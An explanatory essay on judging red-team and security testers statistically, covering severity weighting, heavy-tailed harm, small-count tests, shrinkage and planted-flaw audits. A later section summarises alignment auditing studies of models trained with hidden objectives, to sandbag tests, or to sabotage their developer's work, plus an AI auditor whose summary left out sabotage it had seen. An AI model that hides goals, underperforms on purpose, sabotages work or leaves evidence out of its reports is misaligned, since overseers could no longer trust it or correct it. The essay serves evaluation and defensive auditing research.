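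If level 3 is worth one point and each higher level is worth ten times the one below, the undefended agent's trials total 1,304 points and the defended agent's at least 2,340. The defence appears to have helped when judged by success rate, but to have nearly doubled the harm when judged by the weighted total. Two extra bad trials are too few to show that the defence is dangerous, but they show how easily the two measures can disagree.

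A success rate can also miss severe harm. In another trial, removing some of the agent's tools cut the measured success rate from 40% to zero. But Owiredu-Ashley found that the agent had still leaked information once, through a calendar invitation, which the success check missed because it covered only emails.

### Designing a fair comparison

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) came close to a fair comparison. Ten professionals and several AI agents tested a university network of about 8,000 machines. Both groups had the same scope and worked from the same kind of virtual machine. The researchers' own agent ran for 16 hours, but they scored only its first ten hours to match the time asked of the professionals. They gave points for severity, from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one, and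 added points for technical difficulty.

| Tester | Valid findings | Severity | Difficulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional 1 | 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| AI agent | 9 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| Professional 2 | 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| Professional 4 | 13 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |

If only severity counts, the professional who placed fourth comes first and the winner comes fourth. The total score also includes difficulty, but a judge should assess the two separately, because difficulty is evidence of skill and severity is closer to risk. The winner had also studied the network before the timed test began. The comparison matched hours but not spending. Some versions of the agent cost $18 an hour, against $60 for a professional, so the same budget would have bought more than three times as many agent hours.

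Testing on only one network can't show whether the ranking would hold elsewhere. A crossover design addresses this by having each tester work on every target, in different orders. Suppose North spends 100 hours on a weak chatbot while South spends 100 hours on a hardened payment agent, and then they swap. They report the following numbers of severe findings:

| | Chatbot | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
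| North | 10 (first round) | 4 (second round) |
| South | 18 (second round) | 5 (first round) |

After the first round, North leads by 10 findings to 5 and looks twice as good. After the swap, South has found 1.8 times as many flaws as North on the chatbot and 1.25 times as many on the payment agent. Practice may have helped both teams in the second round. If it raised their findings by the same percentage, it inflated South's lead on the chatbot and shrank it on the payment agent by the same factor, so multiplying the two ratios and taking the square root cancels the effect. The result is √(1.8 × 1.25) = 1.5 in South's favor. A separate calculation is needed to tell whether luck could explain that lead.

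The design works only if the second team tests the same target as the first without having seen the first team's report. Both teams should test a frozen copy while engineers fix the live system, so that severe flaws aren't left open for the sake of the comparison. Two targets are the bare minimum, because a team's lead may only reflect skill with one kind of system, such as chatbots. With four or more, the judge can randomize the order for each team and check whether the lead holds across different kinds of system.

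Results should include the number of severe findings per unit of effort, measured at the same budget for every tester, because testers usually find easy flaws first and the rate tends to fall as they continue. The average cost per finding can understate what an attacker would need to spend. If a tester spends $5,000 and reports 100 jailbreaks, the average is $50. But if all 100 are variants of one trick that took $4,900 to discover, an attacker who needs only one jailbreak would have to spend about $4,900. FAR.AI's technical report makes a similar point and estimates the cost of finding one jailbreak as well as the average. A judge can do the same by recording how much each tester had spent before the first severe finding.

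### When nothing was equal

Most contracts have none of these features, but their results still support some conclusions without a comparison. A confirmed severe finding proves that the flaw exists, whatever conditions it was found under, and the owner can estimate what repairing it was worth.

Reports can also show what a team missed. If South found a critical flaw in a component that North also agreed to test, in the same version and with enough access to find it, North missed it. One miss is weak evidence of overall skill, but it is better evidence than a difference in totals between two unlike targets.

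Sometimes all the differences in conditions favour the team that found fewer severe flaws. If South had less access, fewer hours and a harder target than the other team but still found more severe flaws, correcting for those differences could only increase its lead. We wouldn't know how large the corrected lead would be, or how much of it was due to luck.

When some advantages favor one team and some the other, the judge can ask how large one would have to be to reverse the result. After the first round above, North led by a factor of two, so South is the better team if the chatbot was more than twice as easy to break. The UK AI Security Institute's experts needed about 40 times as long on one model as on another, so a twofold lead on different targets is almost no evidence of skill. A difference in grading is less likely to reverse a very large lead. Wan and colleagues also compared two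 attacks on the same models, and all eight graders scored the same attack higher, by 58 to 91 percentage points.

Detailed logs can partly correct an unfair comparison. If the logs include timestamps, a judge can count only what each tester found in the time the shorter contract allowed, as Lin and colleagues did with their agent. If they include full responses, one grader can apply the same rule to both testers' results. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that these corrections are often impossible because researchers didn't record enough detail. A company that expects to compare testers later should therefore require these logs in every contract.

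## Telling skill from luck when severe findings are few

Two equally skilled testers with the same target, access and budget can produce very different reports, because severe flaws are rare and finding them depends partly on luck. Before crediting the better report to skill, a judge has to work out how often luck alone would produce such a gap. Comparing the average value of the testers' findings is a poor way to tell skill from luck if harm has a heavy tail.

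### What a heavy tail does to averages

If the harm per flaw follows a Pareto distribution with a tail index a of 1.1 and a minimum of 1 unit, the average flaw causes a/(a − 1), or 11 units, of harm, and the top 1% of flaws cause 0.01^(1 − 1/a), or 66%, of the total. A tester whose 50 findings are a random draw from all flaws has only a 39.5% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of finding at least one flaw in that top 1%.

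A tester who misses the top 1% of flaws can expect an average of 3.8 units per finding, about a third of the true average. If two equally skilled testers each report 50 findings, there is a 48% chance that only one of them finds a flaw from the top 1%, which puts that tester well ahead by luck alone. Half of those flaws are worth more than 124 units each, while the other tester's whole report is worth about 190 units.

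The sample average usually comes out too low because most of the harm is in flaws that a small sample probably won't include. According to *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), 92% of observations fall below the true average in an "80/20" distribution. Measures of inequality also come out too low, because a huge new value adds to the total as well as to the top group's part of it, which limits how far it can raise the measured share. In *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, Taleb and Douady (2014) simulated a distribution with a tail index of 1.1, in which the top 1% holds 66% of the total. The measured share averaged 41% in samples of 1,000 and only 61% in samples of 100 million. They also proved that splitting the data and averaging the results makes the error worse, so a company that averages the inequality measured within each red-team report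 will underestimate the inequality among all its flaws.

When the tail is heavy, collecting more findings reduces the error of the average very slowly. With ordinary data, four times as many observations halve the error. With a tail index a between 1 and 2, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−(1 − 1/a)), where n is the number of findings. At an index of 1.1, halving the error takes about 2,000 times as many findings.

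Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, estimates how many observations a heavy-tailed average needs to be as stable as the average of 30 observations from a bell curve. The estimates are 543 for a tail index of 3 and more than a billion for the 80/20 distribution. Both come from a shortcut formula that seems to overstate the problem. Taleb defines equal stability as equal expected error, and applying that definition directly gives about 60 and about 1.6 million. Even 1.6 million is far more findings than any red team will report.

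### Why standard errors and the bootstrap fail

The standard error, the usual measure of how uncertain an average is, understates how wrong the average could be when the tail index is 2 or less. It is the sample's standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size. With a tail index that low, the theoretical standard deviation is infinite, but any sample gives a finite one, which tends to grow as findings accumulate.

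Putting an upper limit on harm makes the true standard deviation finite, but the standard deviation of a sample can still be far lower. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) caps the deaths from a war at the world's population. For conflicts above one size threshold, it estimates that the true standard deviation is about three times the sample figure.

The bootstrap is a popular way to estimate uncertainty without assuming a bell curve. A computer draws a new list of the same length from the original findings, allowing repeats, and calculates its average. It does this thousands of times and uses the spread of the averages as the margin of error.

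Resampling goes wrong with South's report, whose eight findings are worth 1,025 geometric points, an average of 128. About 34% of resampled lists (7/8 to the eighth power) will leave out the critical finding and average 10 or less. The rest will average about 126 or more. This result shows how often the computer picked the critical finding, but not how easily South might have missed that flaw or found one ten times worse, because no resample can include a value larger than the largest in the original list.

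Athreya (1987), in *Bootstrap of the Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, proved that the bootstrap's result stays random however large the sample. Hall (1990), in *Asymptotic Properties of the Bootstrap for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, showed that a few extreme values can determine that result.

Statisticians disagree about the best fix. One option is to draw resamples much smaller than the original list, which works in theory as the list grows. Cornea and Davidson (2012), in *A Parametric Bootstrap for Heavy Tailed Distributions*, found this unreliable except in very large samples. They prefer to estimate the tail from the data and simulate new samples from it, but their method also struggles when the index is close to 1 and the distribution is very lopsided. *PPML and Heavy-Tailed Trade and Factor Flows* (2026) recommends the smaller resamples, which did better in its simulations than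 a method based on an estimated tail. Both methods assume an index above 1, which eight findings are too few to establish.

### When the average is infinite, or harm has a ceiling

When the tail index is 1 or less, as Allodi estimated for attack attempts, the theoretical average is infinite, but any real list of findings has a finite average. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* explains that if testers repeated the exercise many times, the average would occasionally be enormous, so the average from one exercise does not predict the average from the next.

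The average also rises with the number of findings. The largest of n values grows roughly as n^(1/a), where a is the tail index. If a is one-half, doubling the number of findings typically makes both the largest value and the total about four times as big, so the average doubles. A tester who reports twice as many findings therefore looks twice as good per finding without being more skilled.

In practice harm has a ceiling, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, point out that a ceiling makes the mean finite even when the data appear to have an infinite one. They transform the data to remove the ceiling, fit a heavy tail, and convert the result back to get a "shadow mean", which includes possible losses that have not yet happened.

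A simpler calculation shows how much the ceiling matters. Suppose the smallest flaw costs $1,000, the tail index is one-half, and losses are capped at the company's value of $1 billion. The average is then 2√H − 1, where H is the ceiling in units of the smallest loss. Here H is one million, so the average flaw costs about $2 million. A tester with 50 random findings will typically see an average of about $170,000, less than a tenth of that. If the company were worth $4 billion, the true average would double, but the typical sample would look the same. The judge's estimate of the true average would therefore depend far more on the company's valuation than on the tester's report.

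### Counting severe findings

Counting severe findings keeps any single value from dominating the comparison, because a $10 million flaw and a $1 billion flaw each count once. But the count ignores how far each finding is above the threshold.

The standard model is a Poisson process, in which severe findings arrive independently at a steady average rate. Suppose two testers have the same rate and report n severe findings between them. The number that come from the first tester then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin. *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020) gives the chance of heads as

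t₁ / (t₁ + t₂)

where t₁ and t₂ are the amounts of effort. With equal effort, the coin is fair.

Suppose one tester reports three severe findings and another reports none after equal effort. If they are equally good, the chance that all three findings would go to a particular tester is 0.5³, or 12.5%. Either tester could have been the lucky one, so a three-to-none split would happen by chance a quarter of the time, which is a two-sided p-value of 0.25. Five to none gives 0.06, which just misses the usual 5% threshold, and six to none gives 0.03.

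Unequal effort can change the conclusion. If the tester with three findings worked 100 hours and the other worked 300, equal skill would give the first tester only a one in four chance of making each finding. The p-value falls to 2 × 0.25³, or about 0.03.

*A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means* (Krishnamoorthy and Thomson, 2004) describes a more sensitive test. In its example, a buyer finds no weed seeds in one sample of clover and three in the next. The coin-toss test gives a p-value of 0.25, while the new test, which considers every pair of counts and not only those that add up to three, gives 0.088. The new test detects real differences more often, and its false alarm rate only occasionally exceeds the stated level, by a small amount. The judge should choose the test before seeing the results, because the choice can change the verdict.

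Even the convention for calculating a two-sided p-value can determine whether a result falls below 0.05. Fay (2026), in *exactci*, compares 2 events in 17,877 units of exposure with 10 events in 20,000. A standard function in the statistics program R gives a p-value of 0.042. Doubling the smaller one-sided p-value, as in the examples above, gives 0.061.

If North and South put in equal effort, the coin-toss test gives these results:

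| Findings counted | North | South | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| High or worse | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Medium or worse | 10 | 3 | 0.09 |
| All | 60 | 8 | below 0.001 |

The only clear difference between the two teams is that North reports far more minor flaws. No one can tell them apart on severe findings. The 95% range for South's rate of critical findings starts at 1/39 of North's rate and has no upper limit. *Best estimator for bivariate Poisson regression* (2021) advises against estimating such a ratio when one group's expected count is below one.

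The crossover trial, in which North and South swapped a chatbot and a payment agent, produced more data. South led by a factor of 1.5 after the correction for practice. The standard error of the logarithm of that ratio is half the square root of (1/10 + 1/18 + 1/4 + 1/5), or 0.39. The true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 3.2, so even 37 severe findings don't show which team is better.

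### How many severe findings a verdict takes

The number needed depends on how large a difference the judge wants to detect. Suppose one tester truly finds severe flaws r times as fast as the other. With equal effort, that tester will report a share q = r/(1 + r) of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, the two testers together need about

n = (0.98 + 0.84 × √(q(1 − q)))² / (q − 0.5)²

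severe findings. For a doubled rate, q is two-thirds and n is about 68.

| True ratio of rates | Severe findings needed in total | Engagements each, if the slower tester averages 1 severe finding | Engagements each, if the slower tester averages 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 194 | 78 | 388 |
| 2 | 68 | 23 | 114 |
| 3 | 29 | 8 | 37 |
| 5 | 15 | 3 | 13 |

At $60,000 an engagement, 23 engagements for each of two teams would cost about $2.8 million. Few companies would spend that much to learn which team is better. Companies can afford to detect a fivefold difference, though, so comparing teams is sometimes practical.

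The formula is approximate and slightly optimistic. *Sample Sizes to Compare Two Poisson Rates* (Peña, 2012) describes an exact method that guarantees the chosen chance of detection but needs more data. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson recalculated an aircraft example in which an approximate method was meant to give a 90% chance of detecting a doubled failure rate, and found that the actual chance was 88.9%.

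A bigger danger is that severe findings may not be independent. A tester who has one good idea may use it to find several severe flaws in a week, then find nothing for months. Merging reports with the same cause removes some of this clustering. If the variance of the counts is still twice their average, the judge needs about twice as many findings, which means 136 to detect a doubled rate.

### Scoring on a log scale

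A judge who wants the score to reflect the size of each finding can use the logarithm of that size. Seismologists do this with the Richter scale, which is the base-10 logarithm of the largest ground motion recorded, so each extra point means ten times as much motion.

If harm follows a Pareto distribution with index a, its natural logarithm follows an exponential distribution whose mean and standard deviation are both 1/a. These are finite for any index, so standard errors work again when harm is measured in logarithms. At an index of 1.1, about 27 findings from each tester give an 80% chance of detecting that one tester's findings are typically twice as harmful as the other's.

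But the average logarithm describes a typical finding, and the company usually cares about the total. One tester might report a $10 million flaw and a $1,000 flaw, with base-10 logarithms of 7 and 3. Another might report two $100,000 flaws, which score 5 each. Both average 5, although the first tester's findings are worth 50 times as much. A judge can use log scores to assess whether a tester tends to find deeper problems, but not to measure how much harm the testing prevented.

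If flaws at each severity level do ten times as much harm as those one level below, the ratings already form a log scale, with low findings scoring 0, medium 1, high 2 and critical 3. North averages 0.18 and South 0.63. To see how easily luck could produce this gap, suppose all 68 ratings were split at random, 60 to North and 8 to South. South would average at least 0.63 about 6% of the time, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.12. South could also have raised its average by leaving out low findings, so even a clearer result would be hard to trust unless both teams had to report everything.

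The same logarithms also give the best simple estimate of the tail index. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, derive an estimator that, converted from their density exponent to the tail index, is

a = n / [ln(x₁/m) + … + ln(xₙ/m)]

where m is the smallest value in the tail and n is the number of findings at or above it. Its standard error is about a/√n. They suggest at least 50 observations as a rule of thumb.

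Even fifty observations may be too few to tell how much of the harm comes from the worst flaws. If the estimated index is 1.5, its standard error is 0.21 and the 95% range runs from about 1.08 to 1.92. The top 1% of flaws could then account for anywhere from 11% to 70% of the harm.

### Modelling values above a threshold

Insurers have to price losses larger than any they have seen, and they usually do it by modelling only the large ones. McNeil (1997), in *Estimating the Tails of Loss Severity Distributions Using Extreme Value Theory*, applied the method to big fire insurance claims in Denmark. It relies on a theorem that, for a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. For a loss already above the threshold, the chance of exceeding it by more than w is

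(1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ, the shape, equals 1 divided by the tail index. Multiplying this chance by the number of losses expected above the threshold gives the expected number of extreme ones.

Suppose a company has 25 findings worth more than $100,000, and the best-fitting generalized Pareto distribution has a shape ξ of 0.6 and a scale of $150,000. About 8% of such findings would then exceed $1 million, and about one in 480 would exceed $10 million. But the standard error of the shape for n findings is roughly (1 + ξ)/√n, or 0.32 here. If the scale stays the same, the chance that a finding exceeds $10 million is about one in 40,000 with the shape one standard error lower and about one in 90 with it one standard error higher.

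The threshold is hard to choose. If it is too low, the model must fit ordinary findings that don't follow the same pattern, and if it is too high, little data remains. *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026) suggests keeping at least about 20 values above the threshold, however large the whole sample is. *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020) uses simulated samples of 20 to 50 and warns that estimates from small samples can be biased even when the model is correct.

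Clauset and colleagues choose the threshold that gives the closest match between the model and the data. In a deliberately hard test, this method needed about 1,000 values in the tail to work well. They also drew 100 values each from a power law, a log-normal and an exponential distribution, and all three samples looked roughly straight on the kind of graph people often use to identify power laws.

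The method is therefore useless for one tester with a handful of severe findings. At 0.2 severe findings per engagement, a tester would need about 100 engagements to reach 20. A company could pool the findings of all its testers over several years to estimate how bad the worst flaws might be, but the pooled model would describe the company's systems and wouldn't show who tests them best.

### Pulling extreme records towards the average

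Companies often have many testers but only a few records for each, and the best record in a large group usually owes something to luck. Suppose 20 equally skilled testers average 0.2 severe findings per engagement, and each completes four engagements. There is a 62% chance that at least one will report three or more severe findings. That tester's observed rate would be at least 0.75 per engagement, nearly four times the true rate.

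Shrinkage corrects for this by moving each tester's estimate towards the group average, and moving it further when the tester has a shorter record. The judge starts with a prior, a distribution of the rates that testers in this group are likely to have. If the prior is a gamma distribution with shape s and rate r, a tester with k severe findings in t engagements has an estimated rate of

(s + k) / (r + t)

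A prior with a shape of 1 and a rate of 5 is equivalent to one severe finding in five imaginary engagements. A tester with two severe findings in four real engagements then gets an estimate of (1 + 2)/(5 + 4), or 0.33 per engagement, instead of the raw 0.5. A tester with none in four gets 0.11 instead of zero. The correction makes the estimates more sensible but not precise, since the 95% range for the first tester is still 0.07 to 0.80.

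The same prior gives the chance that South is better than North, which is more useful than reporting "no significant difference". Based on one engagement each, South's estimated rate is 0.33 critical findings per engagement and North's is 0.17. The chance that South is better at finding critical flaws is 1 − 0.5², or 75%. If the company has to hire one team now and cares only about critical flaws, South is a reasonable bet, but it will be the wrong choice one time in four. If high-severity findings also count, the teams are tied and the chance is 50%. If one tester has three severe findings and another has none after equal effort, the chance that the first is better is 94%.

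These probabilities depend on the prior, which should come from other testers' records on similar work. The average count per engagement in those records gives the average rate, m. The variance of the true rates, v, is the variance of the counts minus m, using one engagement from each tester. The prior's rate parameter is then r = m/v, and its shape is s = m²/v. If the counts average 0.2 and have a variance of 0.24, then v is 0.04, which gives the rate of 5 and shape of 1 used above.

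But with only 30 past engagements, the estimate of v has a standard error of about 0.1, more than twice v's true value of 0.04. A judge should therefore try several priors. If the prior average stays at 0.2 but the prior is given the weight of two engagements, the estimate for the tester with two findings in four engagements is 0.40. If it is given the weight of twenty, the estimate is 0.25.

If a few testers are many times better than the rest, shrinkage with a gamma prior will also underrate them at first. A tester with ten severe findings in four engagements would get an estimate of 1.2 per engagement, about half the raw rate of 2.5. Before assuming that most of such a record was luck, a judge should check the findings by hand and, if they hold up, repeat the work on another target.

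### Whether lesser findings predict severe ones

All these methods have few severe findings to work with, and a judge who could also learn from less severe ones would need far fewer engagements. Suppose medium findings are ten times as common and depend on the same skill. Counting them would cut the number of engagements needed to detect a doubled rate from 23 to three.

Finding modest flaws may be evidence that a tester can find severe ones. Attackers can combine several modest flaws into a serious attack, so a tester who finds those flaws may be close to finding the attack. Some findings also turn out to be far worse than they first looked, as one of the PHP2Shell flaws did. Threshold models similarly use moderately large losses to predict the largest ones.

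In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, proposed that for every major workplace injury there are about 29 minor ones and 300 accidents with no injury. Many companies later tracked minor accidents as a warning of serious ones. This method can fail when minor and serious accidents have different causes. Before the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers, BP had treated declining injury rates as a sign that its plants were safe, but preventing slips and falls does little to prevent explosions.

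There are some similar warnings in security data. The number of published flaws has grown faster than the number exploited. In Lin and colleagues' test, two professionals had the same number of findings but quite different severity scores. Owiredu-Ashley's defence made successful attacks rarer without reducing the worst outcomes. But none of these cases tracks the same testers over many engagements, which a judge would need to tell skill from luck.

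A company could collect that evidence itself by checking whether testers with more medium findings also have more severe ones. But luck in the severe counts weakens the correlation it would see. With the gamma prior above, true differences between testers account for only a sixth of the variance in severe findings per engagement (0.04 out of 0.24). Even if medium findings measured skill perfectly, their correlation with severe findings would be at most the square root of one-sixth, or 0.41. Detecting a correlation that strong takes records from about 45 testers, and detecting a weaker one takes more. A company with only a dozen records therefore can't tell from a weak correlation whether medium findings are useful.

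The larger problem is that testers may differ in how many severe findings they make for each medium one. Suppose this ratio typically varies between testers by a factor of two in either direction. North leads South by 9 medium findings to 2, a factor of 4.5. Once the judge allows for luck in those counts and differences in the ratio, North's true rate of severe findings could be anywhere from 0.4 to about 50 times South's. More medium findings would reduce the uncertainty from luck, but not the uncertainty from the ratio.

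Near misses are more likely to be informative when they are steps toward the severe outcome. If an agent has to find a password, open an account and send a payment before any money is lost, an attack that gets as far as opening the account gives some evidence about the risk of theft, while a hundred rude replies from the same agent give almost none. The record of partial progress that *GreyZone* recommends can therefore be some evidence of skill if the judge names the steps before testing starts.

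## Testing the testers on planted flaws

Severe flaws usually occur too rarely to show which of two testers is better, but a judge can plant more. Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed this for ordinary programming errors in the early 1970s, and it became known as error seeding. The share of planted errors that testers find measures their skill. It also suggests how many of the program's own errors they missed, provided the planted errors and the program's own are about equally hard to find.

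Biologists count fish in much the same way. They release 100 tagged fish into a lake, and if a later catch contains ten of them, they assume that it also contains about a tenth of the untagged fish. For flaws, if a tester finds s of the S planted flaws and n natural ones, the estimated number of natural flaws is

N = n × S / s

and the tester has missed about N − n of them.

Suppose the company that hired North and South prepares 40 medium flaws and 40 severe (high or critical) ones. It hides a random half of each group in North's copy of its systems and the other half in South's. The natural findings are the ones both teams reported before.

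| | Planted flaws found | Natural flaws found | Estimated natural flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, medium | 12 of 20 | 9 | 15 |
| South, medium | 3 of 20 | 2 | 13 |
| North, severe | 2 of 20 | 1 | 10 |
| South, severe | 10 of 20 | 1 | 2 |

The two estimates of the total number of medium flaws nearly agree, as they should for the same systems, but both are rough. North's true find rate for medium flaws could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, and that uncertainty alone gives a total between 11 and 25.

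The severe estimates, 10 and 2, are much less reliable because each rests on a single natural finding. Even if the company knew that South had a 50% chance of finding each severe flaw, South would find at most one of eight about 3.5% of the time, so the company can't rule out a total of eight.

The planted flaws give far better evidence of skill than the natural severe findings, since each team had only one of those and they gave no way to tell the teams apart. South found 10 of the planted severe flaws and North found 2. If the teams were equally good at finding severe flaws, luck would produce a gap that large only about 1.4% of the time. North is just as clearly better at medium flaws. A judge who combined the two classes would miss both differences, because North found 14 of the 40 planted flaws and South found 13.

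### Thirty developers and seven known flaws

*The Rules of Engagement for Bug Bounty Programs*, by Laszka, Zhao and colleagues, describes an experiment in which Edmundson and colleagues asked 30 hired developers to find seven known security flaws in a small web application by reviewing its code by hand. No developer found all seven, but a random half of the group had a 95% chance of finding them all together.

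These figures imply a low find rate for each person. If every developer had the same chance p of finding each flaw, then

(1 − (1 − p)^15)^7 = 0.95

which gives a p of about 28%. Real flaws differ in difficulty, so this is only a rough average. It does show why seven flaws are too few to judge one reviewer. Among reviewers who all had a 28% find rate, one in ten would find none of the seven and another one in ten would find four or more.

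More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate, so a judge can't rely on a tester's CV instead of a test on planted flaws. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones. Someone who reports everything that looks suspicious will score well on planted flaws unless the judge also counts false alarms.

### Auditing games

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic brought the method to AI models in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams who didn't know the objective to investigate. Three of the four found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). With only four results, the true success rate for such teams could be anywhere from 19% to 99%.

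Researchers can't easily collect more results of this kind, because expert auditors are scarce and can't play again once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how AI auditors can instead play the same game many times from the same starting point. A single AI auditor won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first idea, so Anthropic ran many auditors in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. If auditors succeeded independently, at least one of four would win about 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴), so pooling many of them helped less than one might expect. Either they failed for similar reasons or the right answer was hard to pick out. Anthropic had also developed the auditor on the same game it used for testing, which may have inflated both figures.

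Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of targets. They gave an openly available model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to instil each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, which made 56 models. An AI auditor examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. At the end of each attempt it made ten guesses, and the attempt succeeded if any was right. With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%, and the worst cut it to 22.3%.

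Each of these rates comes from 896 attempts, which suggests a margin of error of about three percentage points, but only for these 56 models. If find rates typically vary by 30 points from one behaviour to another, the margin for behaviours in general is about 16 points, because only 14 were tested. Planting more kinds of flaw would reduce that wider margin, but running the auditor more often wouldn't.

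When auditors get ten guesses, a wrong one does them little harm. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included clean models, so false accusations counted as errors. The red team trained two models to hide their abilities by doing badly on certain tests, and prepared three clean ones, some with odd but harmless habits such as switching languages. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had caught one of the two altered models and wrongly accused all three clean ones. Accusing all five would have made them right about two models instead of one. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

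Results were better in an easier test. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to conceal it, and added two clean models. A researcher working with an AI auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right one time in 32.

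On its own, the AI auditor identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its transcripts contained clear sabotage by the other two, but its overall summary omitted this, and averaging hid it in their scores, which were no worse than the clean models'. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behaviour.

### Known flaws with prices

Testers of ordinary software have larger sets of known flaws to work on, some with prices. In *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) rebuilt 25 real systems containing 40 flaws that had earned bounty hunters between $10 and $30,485. Eight AI agents looked for the flaws, with up to three attempts at each task. Three agents found two flaws each, or 5%, but the flaws they found were worth $1,025, $1,350 and $2,400. The best agent found five, worth $3,720.

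Those scores date from May 2025 and are a poor guide to current models, but they still illustrate well how weighting by money changes a score. The most valuable flaw was worth $30,485, eight times as much as everything the best agent found, so no agent can have found it. On a separate task, repairing flaws, one agent fixed 36 of the 40, but the awards for those 36 came to $14,422, less than half of that one bounty. The agent therefore scored 90% by number but, if the largest award also counted in the repair task, at most 32% by value.

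A money-weighted score shows whether a tester finds the flaws that matter, but with 40 flaws the score may depend mostly on one of them. The difference between $1,025 and $2,400 comes from which two flaws each agent happened to find. A judge should therefore report the find rate for each severity class alongside the money total.

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a similar benchmark for smart contracts, with 117 severe flaws from 40 audits. It scores agents on the share of flaws they find and on the rewards those flaws earned human auditors. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), Peng, Wu and Zhou tested 26 combinations of models and software in March on an earlier version with 120 flaws. The best combination found 47.5% of them. Neither test penalises false alarms. When an agent reports something that isn't on the list, OpenAI has no reliable way to tell whether it is a mistake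 or a real flaw that the human auditors missed.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-bench from 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025, and they also score agents in dollars. On contracts exploited after the models' training data ended, three models together developed exploits worth $4.6 million. Because the benchmark uses contracts that attackers exploited, sponsors' budgets don't affect the score.

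The list of known flaws can itself be wrong, so planted flaws need triage as much as reported ones do. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, reviewed part of EVMbench and judged at least four of its high-severity flaws invalid because the attacks described don't work. Four flaws out of 120 make up 3.3 percentage points of a score, about as much as the 1.7 to 5.0 points Peng and colleagues usually gained by running the same model in different software. OpenZeppelin has an interest in the matter because it is developing its own AI tools, but it gives specific technical reasons that others can check.

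### Running a test

A company that wants to test its testers should start with the severity classes that will decide its choice. If only severe findings matter, planting low-severity flaws wastes effort. Within a class, the planted flaws should cover the kinds that worry the company, since a tester who is good at finding one kind may be poor at another. The company should plant them in a copy of the system that outsiders can't reach, because attackers could exploit a planted flaw like any other.

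Zhang and colleagues have a good method for confirming that a tester found a particular flaw. They run the tester's demonstration on two versions of the software, one with the flaw and one with it repaired. If the demonstration works on the first and fails on the second, it depends on that flaw. The method also reveals planted flaws that don't work, so no tester wastes time on them.

The testers must not know what the company planted, because even a vague hint can change the result. When Zhang and colleagues told their agents the general type of weakness to look for, the total value of the flaws they found almost doubled, from $9,700 to $18,705. The contract can state that the target may contain planted flaws without saying how many or where. It also helps if the reviewers who triage the reports don't know which flaws are planted, since they might be more generous to the ones they recognise.

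Testing on clean targets measures how often testers raise false alarms. Nobody can guarantee that a large program has no flaws, but once the planted flaw has been repaired, any report of it is certainly false. Clean AI models should otherwise resemble the altered ones, or the test may be too easy. Treutlein and colleagues' AI auditor would have caught all three saboteurs if it had compared them with the ordinary released model, which misbehaved much less than either of the clean models in the game.

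Games understate how much false alarms matter, because so many of their targets are flawed. Suppose a tester flags 80% of models with a severe hidden flaw and 20% of clean ones. If half the models in a game are flawed, 80% of the tester's flags are correct, but if only one real model in 20 is flawed, that share falls to 17%.

It takes many clean targets to show that a tester rarely raises false alarms. If a tester raises none on two clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 78%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 10% with the same confidence takes 29 clean targets without a false alarm.

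The judge should score each class separately and decide beforehand how many flaws to plant. If p₁ and p₂ are the two testers' true find rates and p̄ is their average, the number needed per tester, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, is about

n = (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

| True find rates | Planted flaws per tester in that class |
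|---|---|
| 10% and 50% | 20 |
| 50% and 80% | 39 |
| 50% and 65% | 170 |

Giving both testers the same planted flaws can reduce the number needed to tell them apart. The judge then looks only at flaws that one tester found and the other missed. Suppose one tester finds 80% of flaws and the other finds 50%. About 24 flaws are enough if the better tester catches everything the other does, but the judge still needs about 40 if their successes are unrelated.

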